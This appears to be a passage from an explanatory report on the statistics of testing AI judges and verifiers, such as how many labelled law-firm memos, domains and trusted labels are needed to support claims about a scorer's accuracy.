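If *f* is 1% and *n* is 299, the chance of seeing no false acceptances is just under 5%. Zero false acceptances in 299 wrong memos would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the false acceptance rate is at most 1%. If 40% of drafts are wrong, the lawyers would have to label about 750 memos to find 299 wrong ones.

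The firm's limit of 7% is easier to test. The partners could be 95% confident that the false acceptance rate was below 7% if the scorer accepted none of 42 wrong memos, or one of 66. But a good scorer would usually fail a test that small. A scorer with a true rate of 3% would accept none of 42 wrong memos only 28% of the time. With 200 wrong memos, the partners could allow seven false acceptances at the same confidence level, and the 3% scorer would pass about three times in four. Finding 200 wrong memos would mean labelling roughly 500, which would also supply about 300 correct ones for checking the 90% target.

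These numbers assume separate questions, because the scorer's errors on drafts of the same memo tend to cluster. If *m* is the number of wrong drafts per question and ρ is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts on them, the useful sample size is about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If each question has 16 wrong drafts and the correlation between drafts for the same question is 0.3, 299 drafts are equivalent to only about 54 independent ones. Zero false acceptances would then put the upper bound on the false acceptance rate at about 5% instead of 1%. Zhu allowed for this correlation by treating each question as a unit. The 10.4% rate for wrongly ticked items then had a 95% interval from 5.5% to 15.5%, even though the model had given 1,800 verdicts.

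Results for individual subjects often rest on very few answers. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies some of its answers to expert-level questions as correct. In biology and medicine it certified three answers. All three were right, but the 95% interval for the accuracy of certified answers there runs from 44% to 100%.

Small samples can also make a system look worse in a subject than it is. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro examine GPT-5.5's answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The high-confidence answers were right 59% of the time, compared with 31% for the rest. In engineering the order reversed, with 5 of the 16 high-confidence answers right (31%) and 5 of the other 9 (56%). The overall figures conceal this reversal, which would matter to anyone using the system for engineering. But with only 25 engineering questions,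 chance could easily produce a difference of that size. It would be sensible to test more engineering questions before either trusting or dismissing the system in that subject.

### How many domains?

A claim about untested domains requires a sample of domains, each of which counts once, like a trial in the drug studies. Suppose the scorer passes in all of 14 randomly drawn domains. A scorer that fails in 19% of all domains would still pass all 14 about 5% of the time, because 0.81¹⁴ is 0.05. Fourteen passes therefore can't rule out failure in nearly one domain in five. To show with the same confidence that the scorer fails in no more than 5% of domains, it would have to pass in all of 59 randomly drawn domains. If each test needed 200 wrong answers, experts would have to identify 11,800 of them.

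The 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro are not a random sample. All of the benchmark's questions are multiple choice, so a scorer that fails on long prose could pass in every subject.

Researchers also tend to choose domains where they can check the answers. Zhou and colleagues restricted their study to questions with objective answers so that they could measure errors reliably. That made sense for their purpose, but it leaves out domains such as legal advice, where a firm may most want a verifier because checking by hand is expensive.

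Studies sometimes drop domains partway through. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* began with sports as a fifth subject, but removed it because Qwen3-1.7B got all 26 sports questions wrong, which left no correct answers from which to train or test a probe. The decision was reasonable and disclosed, but it left only subjects in which the model sometimes succeeds.

A random draw requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a list of all domains. A firm does have a list of its own practice areas. Suppose there are 20, and the scorer passes in 14 drawn at random. If three of the 20 were failures, the chance of missing all three would be

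(6 × 5 × 4) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 1.8%.

If the scorer failed in two of the firm's practice areas, the chance of seeing 14 passes would be 7.9%. The firm could be 95% confident that the scorer fails in no more than two areas, and any failures would be among the six it had not tested. This is a much stronger conclusion than the same 14 passes would support about domains in general, because the firm's list of practice areas is short and complete. The conclusion holds only while the list, the drafting model and the scorer stay the same.

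### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evidence in each row assumes a scorer frozen in advance, a stated use and error limit, and enough wrong answers on separate questions.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The scorer works on mathematics problems like those already tested | Trusted labels on new problems, and results that beat majority voting and a surface baseline |
| It works on this firm's contract memos | Independent labels from at least two lawyers, on memos by the current drafting model |
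| It transfers from mathematics to contract law | The same labels, with no contract examples in training, tuning or calibration; retention; a comparison with a scorer trained on contract memos; similar difficulty and the same drafting models in both subjects |
| It responds to correctness and not to surface form | High invariance and high sensitivity, on edits that lawyers have checked |
| It works in several named domains | A separate test in each one, with its own error limit and interval |
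| It works in most of the firm's practice areas | Passes in areas drawn at random from a complete list |
| It works in at least 95% of domains, including untested ones | Passes in 59 domains drawn at random from all domains, which nobody can yet list |

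## What can be established when the new domain has few or no trusted labels?

A full test of the scorer could require 500 labelled memos, but the firm's lawyers may have time to label only 100, or none. With 100 labels, the firm can correct a judge's estimate of how many memos are right. Without labels, it can still check whether several judges agree, whether a judge notices known errors, or how well a judge does on easier work. Each of these checks depends on an assumption that the firm can't confirm from the memos alone, because the same unlabelled memos are compatible with opposite verdicts from the partners.

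### Correcting an average with 100 labels

Suppose the firm has 2,100 memos by its drafting model and wants to know what share of them is correct. A judge checks them all, and lawyers label 100 chosen at random. The judge accepts 64 of those 100 and the lawyers approve 60, so the judge's acceptance rate is 4 points too high. The judge accepts 1,340 of the other 2,000, or 67%, so the firm subtracts 4 points and estimates that 63% are correct.

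Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, developed the general method. With 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", the estimate of an average is

(average verdict on the *N* unlabelled memos) + (average of label − verdict on the *n* labelled memos).

The second term cancels the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. The variance of the estimate is

Var(verdict)/*N* + Var(label − verdict)/*n*.

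A large *N* shrinks the first part, but only more labels or a better judge can reduce the second. In the example, the judge wrongly accepted 10 of the labelled memos and wrongly rejected 6. The 95% margin of error is then about 8 points, compared with nearly 10 for the labels alone.

If a judge makes many errors, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the plain average of the labels. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the two. Here the best weights are about 0.65 for the corrected estimate and 0.35 for the label average, which give an estimate of 62% with a margin of error of about 7 points. The firm would have needed about 170 labels to reach that precision without the judge.

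Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the true answer. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with a classifier and 449 without it. To show that the Amazon had lost forest, they needed 21 labels instead of 35. In every application, treating the predictions as labels gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

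The labelled and unlabelled memos must come from the same population. If the lawyers label only the shortest memos, they correct only for the judge's bias on short memos. The method also does not identify which of the 2,000 memos are wrong, so it does not help the firm choose among drafts.

Some researchers calibrate a model on a few expert labels, then have it label the remaining examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 directories of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

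### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many labels a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²).

They prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same verdicts and labels. In the firm's example, ρ² is 0.44, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts can give at most the precision of 179 labels alone, even if the judge checks a million memos.

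Their main theorem covers any judge that agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the effective number of labels. A rule that accepts every answer agrees with the labels exactly as often as the model is right, so the theorem's upper limit on agreement is the rate this rule achieves.

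Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge accepts 80 of the correct answers and rejects the other 10, along with all 10 wrong ones. It agrees with the labels 90% of the time and never accepts a wrong answer, but half of the answers it rejects are correct. Finding that share requires labels. The multiplier is 1.8.

High agreement alone does not guarantee any savings. A judge that accepted 90% of this model's answers at random would agree with the labels 82% of the time and give the right average, but ρ would be zero.

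In experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that judges giving yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the labels' value only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Graded scores helped a little more. The models date from 2024, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

The limit is higher when the judge is better at judging than the model is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make the trusted labels as informative as up to four times as many. This could happen if checking a memo is much easier than writing one, or if the firm uses a weak drafting model to save money. It is least likely when the firm is evaluating a new model that is better than any available judge.

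### Why the firm cannot borrow the correction from mathematics

The company already knows how often its judge errs on mathematics, so the firm might hope to use those results instead of labelling memos. With a true-accept rate *t*, a false-accept rate *f* and a base rate *p*, the judge overstates accuracy by

*f*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *t*)*p*.

If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (*t*) and 10% of incorrect ones (*f*), its average matches the true accuracy when half of the answers are correct. The average is 8 points too low when 90% are correct and 8 points too high when 10% are. The correction can therefore change even if both accept rates stay the same in the new domain.

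If the rates did carry over, the share of memos the judge accepts, *a*, would be enough to give the base rate:

*p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

If *t* and *f* were the same as before, a 58% acceptance rate would mean that 60% of memos are correct. But *t* and *f* often differ between subjects. If the firm knew only that *t* was between 80% and 95% on memos and *f* between 5% and 30%, the share of correct memos could be anywhere from 43% to 71%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. The firm would still need evidence about the rates on its own memos.

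The rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 85 and another 10. Model A matches the judge on the 80 and on the 15 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B is more accurate but scores 85, because it shares 5 of the judge's errors. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens with two-option questions when each evaluated model correctly answers every question the judge does and some others too.

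### Agreement among judges

If the firm has no labels, it can still find a minimum error rate by running several judges and comparing their verdicts. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 20% of memos, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge has an error rate of 10% or more. But the firm can't set an upper limit on their errors by trusting the verdicts they share, because both judges could be wrong about the same memos.

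*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life, in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlations between pairs of raters. Task quality covers requirements that a rater can check. The study treats the other two qualities as subjective.

| Quality rated | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
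|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the two subjective qualities, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Their agreement with one another was therefore not enough to show that they could replace a person. It may still carry some information, because the judges agreed with one another most on task quality, where they also matched people best. It is hard to know how far this pattern extends, since there were only three qualities and only one was checkable.

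Adding judges to a panel helped up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely panels of judges, and one of three people, agreed with the average of the other two people. The correlations given here are converted from the angles they report. On task quality, two judges together did slightly better than the person (about 0.57, compared with 0.55). On linguistic acceptability, five judges reached about 0.38, compared with 0.43 for the person, and the trend suggests that adding more similar judges would not raise the correlation above 0.40. On hallucinations, the projected limit of 0.43 is so close to the person's 0.44 that the difference may not matter.

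The firm would need several lawyers to rate some of its memos to find out which of these cases the memos resemble. Until then, it could use disagreement to decide which memos the lawyers should read first.

### Screening judges without labels

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* tests a procedure for narrowing down a list of judges before experts grade anything. Five judges scored 1,200 pieces of feedback that AI coaches gave dental hygiene students, rating seven qualities that included correctness and safety. Three judges were local models, which an institution can run itself, and two were commercial. A local judge stayed on the list if, for at least four qualities, its correlation with the commercial judges was statistically indistinguishable from the commercial judges' correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B met this standard on six qualities. Granite-4.2-30B met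 it on one and was dropped.

Passing this screen is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. The two commercial judges were not experts, and their safety scores had a correlation of only 0.34, so a local judge could pass on safety while agreeing little with either. The screen is also easier to pass with a small sample, because wider confidence intervals make differences harder to detect. On relevance, Gemma's correlation was 0.16 lower than the one between the commercial judges, but it passed because the confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

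Failing the screen is not conclusive either. Granite gave the top score to 82% of responses for correctness and to 99% for relevance. When most scores are tied, the rank correlation can be low even if the high scores are deserved. A judge would also fail if it differed from the commercial models because it was more accurate.

The study has better evidence against Granite elsewhere. One of the coaches sometimes kept writing until it reached the length limit, usually adding repeated, unrelated or invented text after its feedback. Four other judges scored these 35 responses 0.37 to 0.55 points lower for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Granite's average barely changed, from 0.99 to 0.98. A relevance judge should give such text a lower score, and a person can recognize this without dental training.

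Screening can therefore justify rejecting a judge for a fault that a layperson can recognise, but it cannot justify approving a judge or settle disagreements that require expertise. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the commercial judges, flagged 39 responses for hallucinations that no other judge flagged. These flags may be false alarms, or they may be real errors that the other judges missed. The study proposes that experts review them, but this had not yet happened.

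### Errors of known type

A tester can go beyond obvious faults by using texts that contain known errors. If the firm reverses a holding in one of its memos, the new version is almost certainly wrong, even if the original was wrong too. The firm can therefore produce wrong memos without having a lawyer check each original, and use them to measure how many errors a judge misses. Measuring the judge's false alarms still requires experts, because that test needs correct memos, and a memo without a deliberate error may still contain an accidental one.

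Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured error detection in economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers, too many to check by hand. They classified the errors these papers can contain, in a scheme called CRED, and built a benchmark to measure how many of those errors a verifier finds.

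Models have improved rapidly in a subject much less tidy than competition mathematics. On papers with a single error, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% is recall, the share of known errors that the verifier found. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, as poor papers often do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision separately on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, by having an expert check whether the reported errors were real. That precision may not apply to the model with 99% recall. They also found the verifiers' confidence scores too unreliable to decide which papers didn't need human review.

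How well the 99% result generalizes to ordinary papers depends on how well the benchmark's errors represent natural ones. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that CRED covers every kind of error. If 70% of the mistakes in real papers were of types in the benchmark, a verifier that found 99% of those and 40% of the rest would find about 81% of all mistakes. Even within a type, a natural mistake may be harder to spot because the author believed it and wrote the rest of the paper to fit.

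*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 91 natural errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, from 83 published papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and 6.1% of the errors it reported were real. The early reasoning models' 30% on CRED is a fairer comparison for o3's result than the 99% from Codex 5.6 Sol, which is more than a year newer than o3. That comparison suggests a much smaller gap, some of which could come from differences in subject.

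*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is also a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, built with an automated process because expert reviewers are scarce. Running the same current verifier on automated and natural errors in one subject would show more directly whether its results on automated errors predict its results on natural ones. The firm could do this by comparing a judge's results on altered memos with its results on mistakes that partners caught in past drafts.

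### Later outcomes

A retraction is a label that arrives after the work is finished. The firm could get similar labels from court decisions. If a memo advised that a clause was enforceable and a court later struck the clause down, the firm would have some evidence that the memo was wrong. It could then check whether the verifier had accepted the memo.

Judging a legal memo by the outcome of the case assumes that the outcome depends mainly on whether the memo was correct. But a client may lose even when the memo correctly estimated a 70% chance of winning. One such loss is little evidence against the memo, but if clients won only 40 of 100 cases with that estimate, the firm would have good reason to distrust the memos.

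The memos that reach a court are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose 800 of 1,000 memos are correct, and 2% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones lead to a court decision. The firm would learn the outcomes of 16 correct memos and 30 wrong ones, and might conclude that 65% of its memos are wrong when the true figure is 20%. Retractions are similarly selective, since they cover only errors that somebody noticed.

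If the firm uses only memos that the judge accepts, it could learn how often accepted memos fail, but not how often the judge rejects good ones. To estimate that, it could have lawyers review a random sample of rejected memos.

Court decisions may also take years, by which time the firm will probably have replaced both the drafting model and the judge. The firm could test a new judge on old memos whose outcomes it knows, but a model trained after a decision may have read about it, in which case the firm would be testing the judge's memory. The old memos would also contain an older drafting model's mistakes.

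### Easier cases

The firm's lawyers may be able to label routine memos quickly even if difficult ones take days. A judge that fails on routine memos is a poor candidate for difficult ones, while one that passes might do well on them, but only if its errors change predictably with difficulty.

Suppose the judge accepts 2% of wrong memos at the easiest level, 4% at the next and 8% at the hardest level the lawyers can label. At the level after that, its false-accept rate will be 16% if it doubles again, or 12% if it rises by another four points. Neither forecast will hold if the harder memos contain a new kind of mistake that the judge can't detect, such as missing a conflict between two lines of cases.

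Li and Zhu's verifier carried over from easier problems to olympiad ones, which is some evidence that this can work in mathematics. But difficulty is rarely the only thing that changes in practice, and the judges that Singh and colleagues fine-tuned did worse just because the questions were new. Experts also tend to agree on easy cases, as the filtering in *TASTE* illustrates, so these cases provide little evidence about the memos on which the partners disagree.

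The firm could instead divide a difficult memo into easier questions. A junior lawyer who can't assess the whole argument may be able to say whether a cited case supports a particular sentence. The firm can use these narrow labels to test whether the judge handles citations correctly, even in the hardest memos, but not whether it detects a missing case or a conclusion that doesn't follow from sound parts.

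### Limited uses

The table gives one use that each kind of evidence could support and the main condition on that use.

| Evidence | What the firm could do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random labels and a judge's verdicts | Report the drafting model's accuracy with a margin of error | The labelled memos come from the same population as the rest |
| Disagreement among judges | Decide which memos partners read first | Partners still read a sample of the memos on which the judges agree |
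| Label-free screening | Drop a judge that overlooks obvious faults | Experts test the judges that remain |
| Known errors | Add a check for those types of error | Lawyers confirm what the check flags, and its silence does not count as approval |
| Later outcomes | Stop using a judge whose accepted memos keep failing | The firm allows for which memos produce outcomes |
| Easier cases | Use the judge on routine memos like those tested | Partners check the difficult ones themselves |

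With no labels, the safest of these uses is deciding the reading order, as long as the partners eventually read every memo. A bad judge would then waste some of their time, but it would not cause a wrong memo to go out unread. Each memo they read also gives the firm a label. To use those labels for the correction, the firm should choose some memos at random from the start, because the ones that judges disagree about are not typical.
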